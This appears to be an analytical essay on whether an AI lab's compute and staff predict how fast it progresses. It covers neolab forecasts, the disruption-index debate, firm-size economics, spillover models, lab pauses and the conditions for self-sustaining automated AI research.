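| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | $1.1 billion | A large planned Nvidia cluster on Google Cloud | No model |
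| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | About $1 billion | Not known | No model |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | First round not closed | Google is its cloud partner | No model |

SSI and Reflection AI have taken opposite approaches to hiring. SSI has about 50 people and has raised about $160 million per person. Reflection has about 230 people, up from roughly 60 a year earlier, and has raised $20 million per person. If both labs eventually release models, comparing them may help show whether a new research startup gains more from spending on chips or from hiring more researchers.

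Thinking Machines released its first production model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company admitted that it was "not the strongest overall model available today", as The Decoder reported, and hoped customers would value how easily they could adapt it. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 but nearly twice its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines also used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data, so Inkling partly copies that model.

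Inkling led all American open-weight models at its release with an index score of 41, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). By October, the unchanged model's score had fallen to 25 because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones. On the next major version of the index, listed in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*, Inkling scores 12, Inkling-Small 13 and the newer Inkling 2 Small 31. The last two scores suggest that Thinking Machines improved its small models a lot in about four months, but in October the company was still very far behind the leaders.

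On October 16, Reflection released the weights and post-training methods for Beam, its first open-weight model (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). The company considered Beam competitive with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (CNA, *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*) but admitted that it was weaker than Kimi K3. Beam uses 23 billion parameters at a time and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which implies 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, about the same as DeepSeek V3 nearly two years earlier.

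Its reinforcement learning probably took more compute. Reflection used 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection AI、501BのオープンウェイトAI「Beam」。アメリカがオープンウェイトモデルで中国勢に対抗* (2026). Even if each chip had only matched an H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A university or small startup could not easily afford this.

Beam's results are poor considering what Reflection pays for compute. Six weeks of its rent for Colossus 2 would cover what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined. Yet Beam scored 30 on the index, while Artificial Analysis reported a score of 42 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash on a slightly earlier version. But Reflection had been renting chips at Colossus 2 for only about four months by then, and Z.ai had much more experience building models. FutureSearch cites a report that Reflection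 plans a larger model for early 2027, which will be a better test of what it can do with its compute.

### When neolabs might reach the frontier

FutureSearch is a forecasting company that helped produce the timelines for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It estimated when each neolab would first have a frontier model. If a lab releases models, one must rank in the top five on a recognised index. If it doesn't, credible reporting and independent experts must establish that its model is good enough. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

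| Lab | Median date | Range | Median compute, end of 2028 | Median capital raised by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 GW | $12.5 billion |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 GW | $7.6 billion |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 GW | $8.8 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 GW | $4.5 billion |
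| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 GW | $6.5 billion |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 GW | $2.6 billion |

FutureSearch expects both startups to have less compute at the end of 2028 than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It expects SSI to have less than a sixth of what OpenAI had, and Thinking Machines about half.

These dates are not independent evidence that size matters, because FutureSearch assumed that it does. According to its explanations, it started with each lab's record and plans, then moved the date later because competing with much richer incumbents is difficult. It added a few months for SSI and several years for Discovery Loop. The dates also closely follow how much money FutureSearch expects each lab to raise, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation with expected compute is only 0.49, mainly because Reflection has an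 early date despite its low compute forecast.

In FutureSearch's median forecasts, SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines each take about seven years from their founding to reach the top five. Anthropic took only about five years to reach first place, and xAI had competitive models after about two. FutureSearch may be too pessimistic, or the growing cost of training may have made it harder for new labs to catch up.

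FutureSearch's "never" can mean that a larger company buys the lab first, not necessarily that the lab's methods failed. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* also describes acquisition as likely for promising startups that lack resources. Meta has already tried to buy SSI, which was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion at the time. After Sutskever refused, Meta hired SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was discussing either a larger investment in Reflection or buying it outright.

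In August 2026, FutureSearch forecast a median release date of January 25, 2027 for Reflection's flagship model, with a 10% chance of release by October 15. Reflection released the model, Beam, on October 16. A single early release is weak evidence of FutureSearch's accuracy, and releasing a model is much easier than reaching the top five. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11% chance of having the best open-weight model at any time before 2028. In October, Beam was 16 points behind the leader, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

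FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab builds a serious competitor to their models, and it sees investing in neolabs as a bet against AI rapidly improving itself. Sutskever, by contrast, expects the current approach to "go some distance and then peter out", and thinks a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. If he is right, the large labs' present lead matters less, and SSI has more time to test its ideas.

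### Labs that language-model rankings may miss

Some neolabs are not trying to build better language models, so a low benchmark score, or no score, is weak evidence about their progress. LeCun thinks language models cannot lead to human-level AI. AMI Labs is developing world models, which learn to predict how situations change, and a text-only benchmark would not measure most of what such a model can do. Silver compares human-written data to a fossil fuel and wants AI to learn from its own experience instead. An early success at Ineffable might be a system that masters difficult tasks through reinforcement learning but can't answer ordinary questions.

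Discovery Loop wants to automate the experiments that machine-learning researchers run. It could do this with other companies' models and speed up AI research without releasing a frontier model of its own. Its work might then help the large labs more than it helps any small lab, especially since Google both invests in the company and supplies its cloud computing.

FutureSearch accepts much of this criticism. It says that AMI Labs could succeed in ways that FutureSearch's measures don't capture, and that Ineffable's date is late partly because a lab with a different method would need a long time to produce something that rankings can measure. The objection applies much less to Thinking Machines and Reflection, which have released language models for the kinds of tasks the rankings cover.

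But poor measurement is not evidence that these labs are progressing quickly. The labs could provide evidence by testing their systems against language models on tasks suited to their methods, such as controlling robots or learning an unfamiliar game from little experience. If a small lab beat the large labs on such tasks with much less compute, that would strongly support Sutskever's view that new ideas can make up for a lab's smaller size.

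### Choosing Anthropic over Google

Forecasters' rankings of the largest labs can also differ from a ranking by resources. In January 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five companies to predict which would have the best AI at the end of the year, with 1 as the best rank.

| Lab | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | R&D automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
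| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, and would still have been first without the column for models. FutureSearch chose Anthropic anyway because it considered talent and the use of AI to speed up research more important than data and chips. If the columns for talent and AI use count double, Anthropic leads with an average of 2.1 to Google's 2.3 (lower is better).

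The choice looked good in September, when Anthropic led the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index the following month. Talent rankings are also subjective, and a lab with excellent models can easily appear to have the best researchers.

FutureSearch probably underestimated Anthropic's compute. It ranked the company last of the five, but Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 put Anthropic third. FutureSearch also predicted that a shortage of compute would not slow Anthropic much. Anthropic did run short in the spring, but it soon rented much more compute, so its success is weak evidence that a lab can lead with few chips.

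## Studies of team and firm size outside AI

Sutskever's belief that a small lab can find ideas the large ones miss resembles a well-known finding about scientific teams. Outside AI, researchers have compared millions of papers and thousands of companies, but most measured size by the number of authors on a paper or by a company's sales, which are poor proxies for an AI lab's research staff or compute.

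### Small teams and disruptive work

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams tended to introduce new ideas and large teams to develop existing ones.

Their measure, the disruption index, uses citations. If a paper replaces earlier work, later authors should cite it without citing the work it built on. If it extends earlier work, they should cite both. The index is

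$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

where *N*<sub>F</sub> is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*<sub>B</sub> is the number that cite both, and *N*<sub>R</sub> is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Scores run from −1 for work that purely develops earlier ideas to 1 for work that completely displaces them.

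Suppose a new paper cites one earlier paper. Of ten later papers, six cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the earlier one. The new paper scores (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, so it is moderately disruptive.

An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), reported that single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes. Evans thinks large teams avoid risk. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, he compared their work to "blockbuster sequels".

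The evidence is weakest for the fields closest to AI. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, but the data on papers cover only journals. Computing was also one of the few fields where the pattern consistently did not appear. The software data began with 16 million projects on GitHub, but in the 2017 version only 26,900 had the links needed to calculate the index, and 69% of those got the maximum score.

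### The dispute over the disruption index

Critics object that the index penalises long reference lists. Suppose the paper in the example had a second reference. Two of the six papers that cited only the new paper also cite this reference, and ten other papers cite only this reference. Four papers now cite only the new paper, four cite it along with a reference, and 12 cite a reference but not the new paper. The score falls from 0.4 to (4 − 4)/20 = 0, although the paper's contribution is the same. Large teams tend to cite more references, so the index may understate how disruptive their work is.

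Reference lists, like teams, have grown over time. The average article in *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. After controlling for the number of references and citations in 7.8 million papers, they found that disruption rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between teams of two and teams of 25.

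Wu and two other colleagues replied that this analysis counted citations for only five years, which is too short because small teams' work takes longer to gain recognition. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), they repeated the critics' regressions and found that counting citations for ten years or more restored small teams' advantage.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested whether small teams are more disruptive by running 320 versions of the analysis on about 108,000 papers. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 69% of the versions. Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the versions they considered flawed, such as those with a five-year limit and those that ignored differences between individual authors. Small teams were more disruptive in 58 of the 60 that remained.

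But the effect was small. Going from two authors to seven lowered disruption by an average of 5% of a standard deviation, while the gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile was 30% of a standard deviation. If the same is true in AI, whom a startup hires matters much more than keeping its teams small.

Huang and Xie (2026) reopened the argument in October with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers, and the advantage of small teams reversed. Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, which calculates disruption against one reference at a time and averages the results. In the example, the paper scores 0.4 against its first reference and 0.22 against its second, for an average of 0.31, so adding a reference lowers its score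 much less than under the original index.

Across 47 million papers, the new measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It also distinguished famous discoveries better than the original index did. A randomly chosen Nobel Prize-winning paper scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 98% of the time on the new measure, compared with 73% on the original.

Lin, Yang and Wu replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026) that the new measure confuses importance with disruption. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, at most 100 later papers can cite both, so the paper's score against that reference must be at least 0.8. Most references have few citations, so a famous paper nearly always gets a high average score. For example, one Nobel-winning paper from 1995 repeated in sodium a discovery that another team had just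 made in rubidium. It scored −0.55 on the original index but +0.61 on the new one.

When Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams were still more likely to write papers in the most developmental 5%. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive ones. Any advantage small teams have in disruption is probably slight, and the disruption index doesn't measure how fast teams make progress.

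### Research spending and firm size

*Who Does R&D and Who Patents?* (Bound, Cummins and colleagues, 1984) examined 1976 data on 2,595 American manufacturers. Among those that reported research spending, large firms spent about the same share of their sales on it as small ones. Firms with sales of $1–10 billion accounted for 48% of all sales and 51% of all research spending. *Firm Size and R&D Intensity* (Cohen, Levin and Mowery, 1987) found that a firm's size explained less than 1% of the variation in research spending relative to sales, while its industry explained nearly half.

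Large firms, however, get fewer patents and new products per research dollar. *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) explains that they still spend heavily on research because they can spread the cost of an improvement over more output.

The table shows how this works for two carmakers choosing among three research projects. Each project would cost $50,000.

| Project | Saving per car | Gain on 10,000 cars | Gain on 1 million cars |
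|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| B | $1 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| C | $0.10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

The small carmaker should pay only for A. The large one should pay for all three, which triples its research spending but increases the saving per car by only 11%. Its research looks inefficient, but it ends up with better technology and much more profit. In the same way, a large AI lab could progress faster than a small one while getting less progress per dollar. It also has more reason to pay for small improvements, because a 1% cut in inference costs is worth far more to a lab with a billion users.

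Patent counts probably understate what large firms achieve. Clancy and Dyèvre, in *Big firms have different incentives*, describe evidence that large firms do more research on processes, such as cheaper ways to make an existing product. Firms patent these improvements less often, partly because secrecy protects them better. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, argue that process improvements are also harder to sell to other firms, so their value depends more on how much the firm itself produces. Training methods are a kind of process, and labs with closed models keep many of theirs secret. Counting published AI methods could therefore make large labs look less inventive than they are.

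The pattern is not universal. *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1995), a survey of 12 American drug companies, found that larger firms spent less to develop each approved drug. *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1996) found that large drug companies benefited from sharing fixed costs and using knowledge from one research programme in another, and that they were better at learning from other firms' discoveries. Drug research may resemble frontier AI more than manufacturing does, because drug companies and AI labs both run expensive tests of ideas that worked at a small scale.

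*Research Scientist Productivity and Firm Size* found that individual inventors were more productive at larger firms in the drug and semiconductor industries. Large firms could still get fewer patents per dollar if they spend more on each inventor. Similarly, a researcher at a large AI lab with ten times more chips than one at a startup might achieve more overall but less per chip.

### Why incumbents may avoid replacing their products

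Even a firm that is good at research may not want to develop certain inventions. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the monopolist already profits from the product that the invention would replace. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion from a product, and a better one would earn $12 billion but end sales of the old one. The company would gain only $2 billion from the new product, while a startup would gain the full $12 billion. If development cost $5 billion, only the startup would have a reason to pay for it.

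Clancy and Dyèvre suggest that Google may have been slow with chatbots because they threatened its search advertising. They also describe a study by Akcigit and Goldschlag that followed inventors who changed jobs. Those who joined large, established firms filed 6% fewer patent applications than similar inventors who joined young firms, but earned 13% more. The large firms may have assigned them to work that didn't threaten existing products. The two groups could also have differed in ways the data didn't capture.

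Arrow's result holds only if nobody else can enter the market. He saw a temporary monopoly that newcomers could challenge as closer to competition. If a startup is about to launch the better product, the incumbent will lose its $10 billion whatever it does, so it has as much reason as the startup to invest. Leading AI labs are closer to this case. OpenAI has repeatedly replaced its own best model, knowing that a rival would soon have overtaken it.

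Incumbents may still hesitate to adopt a method that requires them to rebuild everything. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Schmitz and Levine, 2008) offers another theory of why monopolists innovate less, based on the disruption of switching to a new technology. A neolab with no customers does not face this disruption.

### Why steady progress takes more researchers

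In some fields, maintaining the same rate of progress requires ever more research. Chip density has doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that sustaining this rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports their estimate that research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8% a year.

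Since progress was steady, research effort must have risen by about 6.8% a year to compensate. Doubling every two years is logarithmic growth of about 35% a year, so the return to research, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, was about 5. Their main estimate for AI algorithms is 1. If both figures are right, AI labs have to expand their research much faster than chipmakers did to sustain the same rate of improvement. A small lab with a constant budget would gradually slow down unless it could keep using others' advances.

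The finding depends on treating every doubling as an equal amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that after 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as many components as the first. With 18 times as many researchers, each researcher adds nearly 2 million times as many components. Whether research got harder therefore depends on whether progress is measured in doublings or in components, and comparisons using points on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the choice of scale in the same way.

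A different explanation is that companies have become worse at research. *Outsourced R&D and GDP Growth*, a 2016 working paper from the Census Bureau, found no evidence that research had become harder. It estimated that firms' research productivity had fallen by 65%, and attributed the drop mainly to outsourcing. On this view, a well-managed small lab could outperform a larger one that had let its research decline.

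The chip figures, like those for the return to research in AI, track a whole industry over time, so they can't show whether a large firm makes faster progress than a small one.

### Adding people to a project

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New programmers take time to learn the project, and experienced ones have to stop work to teach them. Everyone also has more people to coordinate with. If each of *n* people needs to talk to all the others, the number of links is

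$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A team of ten has 45 pairs of people and a team of 100 has 4,950, so ten times the staff means 110 times as many pairs. If every pair talked for half an hour a week, each person would spend four and a half hours talking on the team of ten, and on the team of 100 nearly 50 hours, which would leave no time for other work.

Real organisations avoid this by dividing the work. Ten teams of ten, whose leaders all talk to one another, have only 495 links. Dividing the work is most effective when teams can work separately. Researchers testing unrelated ideas in small training runs need little coordination, while those preparing one large training run need a lot, because a change to the data or the model's design can affect everyone else. The parallelisation penalty should therefore vary with the kind of work.

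Brooks's law is about adding people in the middle of a project, whereas a lab that hires a year before it needs the staff has time to train them. The law is a good reason to doubt that a struggling lab can recover within weeks by hiring hundreds of people, but a weaker reason to expect a lab of 2,000 to be slower than one of 200.

### Small teams in large labs

A large lab can organise its research in small teams. Google's Transformer paper had only eight authors. If small teams are better at finding new ideas, a lab with 2,000 researchers could divide them into 400 teams of five. It could then devote its computing power to the best result, which an independent team of five could not afford to do.

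Arrow saw a similar advantage in large companies. Research is risky, and failure is hard to insure against because insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed. A company with many small projects can absorb the losses itself. But teams in one company share managers, and often share beliefs about what will work, so they may all overlook the same idea. Evans recommends funding many small, largely disconnected efforts, as a venture capitalist would.

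That is a better argument for having many startups than for betting on any one of them. If ten AI startups each had an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded.

Neolabs such as SSI also have much more money per person than the small teams and firms in these studies. Wu and colleagues found in 2017 that small teams with government funding were no more disruptive than large teams, possibly because funding agencies prefer safe proposals. Investors who back a lab with no product may be willing to take more risk than those agencies, but they also expect results eventually.

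Arrow thought that individual talent mattered much more than the firm, and that renting out equipment would let more people do research outside large companies. Neolabs can now rent chips from cloud companies this way. A study that ranked firms by sales would put SSI at the bottom, though most large manufacturers could not match its research budget.

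## What a null relationship would mean for forecasts of AI timing

Suppose good data on every serious AI lab showed a null relationship, meaning that a lab's size did not predict how fast its models improved. Whether we could conclude that spending on chips and researchers does little to advance AI, and that forecasts based on the growth of this spending are wrong, would depend on the reason for the null.

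### Four possible reasons

Perhaps adding compute and researchers doesn't speed up progress. If progress depended on a few gifted people who needed little equipment, doubling or halving the field's budget would not change when breakthroughs happened.

A null relationship could also mean that returns diminish steeply. A lab might need a few hundred researchers and tens of thousands of chips to work at full speed, but gain almost nothing from more. Further growth in spending would then do little to speed up the field, but deep cuts would still slow it down. A comparison that included much smaller labs would show an effect of size.

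Knowledge may instead spread so quickly that small labs benefit from large labs' research almost as much as the large labs do. In that case, spending still speeds up AI progress, but at small labs as well as large ones.

Size may also matter without its effect being visible in the data. Suppose a lab's speed rises with its effort to the power 0.3, so that ten times the effort makes it twice as fast. OpenAI had 2.8 times SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025, which would make it only 36% faster. In the year to September 2026, the five leading labs' gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index differed by a factor of 2.4, so other causes could easily obscure a 36% advantage. Selection makes the effect even harder to detect, because small labs that fail rarely appear in the data.

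### Own effort and the field's effort

A simple formula separates these cases. Let *e* be one lab's research effort, counting both people and chips, and let *W* be the effort of the whole field:

$$\text{speed of progress} = k\,e^{a}\,W^{b}$$

The exponent *a* measures how much a lab gains from its own effort. The exponent *b* measures how much it gains from everyone's, through published papers, staff who change jobs and distillation. *k* is a constant.

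Labs that work at the same time share the same *W*, so comparing them measures only *a*. If Large has ten times Small's effort, it is 10<sup>a</sup> times as fast. But when every lab doubles its effort, *e* and *W* both double, and each lab becomes 2<sup>a+b</sup> times as fast. A forecast of when the field will reach some capability therefore depends on *a* + *b*.

The table compares four cases. The last three columns describe a lab with a fifth of the field's effort, about Anthropic's share of the five leading labs' compute at the end of 2025.

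| *a* | *b* | Large's speed relative to Small's | Speed if every lab doubles its effort | Speed of the one lab if only it doubles | Rivals' speed if only it doubles | Rivals' speed if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.2x | 1.41x | 1.41x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.8x | 1.41x | 1.24x | 1.05x | 0.95x |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1x | 1.41x | 1.10x | 1.10x | 0.89x |
| 0 | 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |

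Large and Small progress equally fast in both of the last two rows, so you couldn't distinguish these rows by comparing labs. Yet doubling the whole field's effort speeds up AI progress by 41% in one row and has no effect in the other.

Suppose the best models need another 30 points on the index to reach some capability, and the frontier is rising by 15 points a year. The capability is two years away. If every lab doubled its effort, the wait would fall to 17 months in any of the first three rows. If a chip shortage halved everyone's effort, it would grow to 34 months. A forecaster who had found no difference between Large and Small, and concluded that effort was useless, would predict two years in every case. (The example ignores the fact that improvements get harder to find, so that effort has to keep growing just to maintain the pace.)

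Most trend forecasts avoid this mistake because they follow the whole field. Epoch AI, for example, bases its trend in the best score on whichever models held the record, so a null relationship between labs would not change it. The mistake is more likely when someone uses a comparison between labs to predict the effect of a slowdown in compute. Such a slowdown is quite possible. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

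The forecast also assumes that labs keep spending. If *a* were zero, any lab could cut its research budget without slowing down, but if they all did, *W* would collapse. The labs spend billions, which suggests they think *a* is well above zero. They could be wrong, but they know more about their own research than outsiders do.

### Predicting who arrives first

If *a* is near zero, a lab's budget does little to help predict whether it will win. Its current position still helps, because a lab that is ahead stays ahead if its rivals are no faster. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's best model was less than a month behind Anthropic's, and one good or bad training run could reverse a gap that small.

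Extra funding would not help a lab pull ahead either. In the third row of the table, a lab that doubles its effort becomes 10% faster, but so do its rivals. Investors would pay for progress that mostly benefits other companies, though the public would get the new capability sooner.

More labs would also be able to reach each capability. In September 2025, OpenAI was the only lab with a model that scored 150 on the index. A year later at least eight labs had one, including Moonshot, Z.ai and Thinking Machines, which have much less compute than the leaders. A safety rule that applied only to the five largest labs would have delayed the spread of that level of capability by only months.

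### When one lab pauses

If each lab's progress depended only on its own effort, a lab that stopped its research would fall behind without slowing its rivals. With strong spillovers, the pause would also slow its rivals. In the third row of the table, the other labs lose about five weeks of progress when a lab with a fifth of the field's effort pauses for a year.

A pause by several labs could do far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for all frontier labs to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If those four labs stopped completely, Meta would be the only one of the five still working, with 16% of the five labs' combined compute. If only its own effort mattered, it would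 continue at full speed. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 0.5, its speed would fall by 60%. Spillovers therefore make a partial agreement more effective because it also slows the labs that keep working, as long as the labs that stop research also stop supplying them with knowledge and models.

Pausing work on one model may not reduce a lab's effort much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments in August. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of the decline by moving chips to other models. A lab that stopped research altogether might also rent its chips to rivals, as SpaceXAI did with Colossus 1.

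### How far one lab can move the date

The gaps between labs give a rough limit on how much any one of them matters. In September 2026, OpenAI's best model was less than a month behind Anthropic's, and the best model from any other company was about four and a half months behind Anthropic's. Chinese labs have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which is often a decade or more.

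But followers achieved these short lags partly by copying, so the measured lag is a lower limit on how long the delay would have been if the leaders had never built their models.

If research effort triples every year, a lab that borrows nothing from others would be about two years behind the leader with a tenth of its effort, like Small in the earlier example, and about four months behind with two-thirds. Losing one of several similar leaders might then delay a capability by months, while losing all of them could delay it by two years. The delay could be even longer if a lost lab had an unusual idea that nobody else was close to finding.

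The number of labs has a smaller effect, which comes from luck. Suppose eight labs have about the same expected date for reaching a capability, but their actual dates vary independently with a standard deviation of six months. On average, the first lab would reach it eight and a half months before the expected date. With only five labs, the first would reach it seven months before. Removing three labs would delay the first arrival by about a month and a half, even if those three were no faster than the others.

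### From human researchers to AI researchers

Some forecasts depend more on AI systems taking over AI research than on today's budgets. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI can do this work at an expert level, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These AI systems would improve the algorithms, which would allow the same chips to run more AI researchers.

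A null relationship seems to undermine the idea that millions of researchers would speed up AI progress, since it would mean that labs with thousands are no faster than labs with hundreds. Even if each tenfold increase in staff made a lab 10% faster, a thousandfold increase would make it only about a third faster.

The argument works if the null result comes from steeply diminishing returns to labour, but not if it comes from spillovers. With spillovers, small labs keep up by using other people's research, and a large increase in total research could still speed up everyone. AI researchers could also differ from extra hires in speed and quality. Hiring only adds people who work in parallel, but an AI system that thinks 50 times faster can also finish a chain of dependent steps 50 times sooner, and every copy can be as good as the best.

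### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines slower researchers to test the claim that faster ones would add little. It compares three companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
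| Their quality | All equal to the median at a leading lab | Similar to a leading lab's after rapid hiring | All among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose 200,000 AI researchers each work 50 times faster than a person. They would do 50 years of work in one year, using 10 million chips. The table shows this as 50 years of work at human speed, with a fiftieth of the chips available at any time.

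SlowCorp has the same compute as NormalCorp but a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody of exceptional ability. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so the post puts the expected speed-up there at 10x or more too, with a best guess of 20x. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do badly but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why returns to labour would fall sharply at almost exactly the size of today's labs.

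One explanation could be that duplication gets worse as a company grows. The post allows for this by making the increase in staff much larger than the decrease. With a parallelisation exponent (λ) of 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000, the two steps are worth about the same, 3.1x and 3.2x.

A stronger objection is that labs have adapted to the mix of people and chips they have now. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and one commenter pointed out that a company suddenly given that many would hardly know how to use them. If the industry had always had so few researchers, it would have automated more of its experiments and found ways to finish training runs in a day. SlowCorp would then do much better, and the comparison would imply a smaller speed-up for AutomatedCorp. The commenter couldn't say how much smaller, because they found such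 an industry too hard to imagine.

The post argues that chips are unlikely to become a strict limit, because compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet and has remained useful throughout. A critic replied in the comments that progress may depend on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which has not grown in the same way. AutomatedCorp would have no more of these than NormalCorp. It could work on smaller models instead, such as those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, giving up a little over four years of algorithmic progress. But the critic doubted that any number of experiments on models like GPT-2 would have produced reasoning models.

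Unlike real small labs, the three companies also can't copy from anyone. If small labs keep up through spillovers, the post's guess about SlowCorp could still be right, because SlowCorp has to make all its discoveries itself. If small labs kept up without copying, that would be good evidence that SlowCorp would do better than the post's guess.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

Whitfill and Wu worked out the conditions under which fully automated research would cause an intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve ever faster without more chips. Those conditions depend on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ). In their production function, φ describes how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones, and γ is the weight on compute.

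| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research input. An explosion then requires each improvement to make the next one so much easier that even a fixed human staff would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible. Automation could still give a large one-off boost before the shortage of chips limited progress.

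When σ is 1 and compute has a weight of 0.67, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 26%. When σ is above 1, research input eventually grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, and so to the efficiency of the algorithms they run on.

If φ is below 1, these conditions are easier to judge in terms of the return to research, λ/(1 − φ). The return has to exceed 1 when substitution is easy (σ above 1), and 3 when σ is 1 and compute has a weight of 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that imply returns between about 0.35 and 2.2, so an explosion is possible with easy substitution, but every estimate is too low for one at σ = 1.

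Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether acceleration could sustain itself before research is fully automated. By their estimate, tripling the efficiency of methods raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points. At a return to research of 1, research effort has to triple over those 7 points to maintain the rate of progress. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%, and a larger increase would speed up progress even without more chips or human staff.

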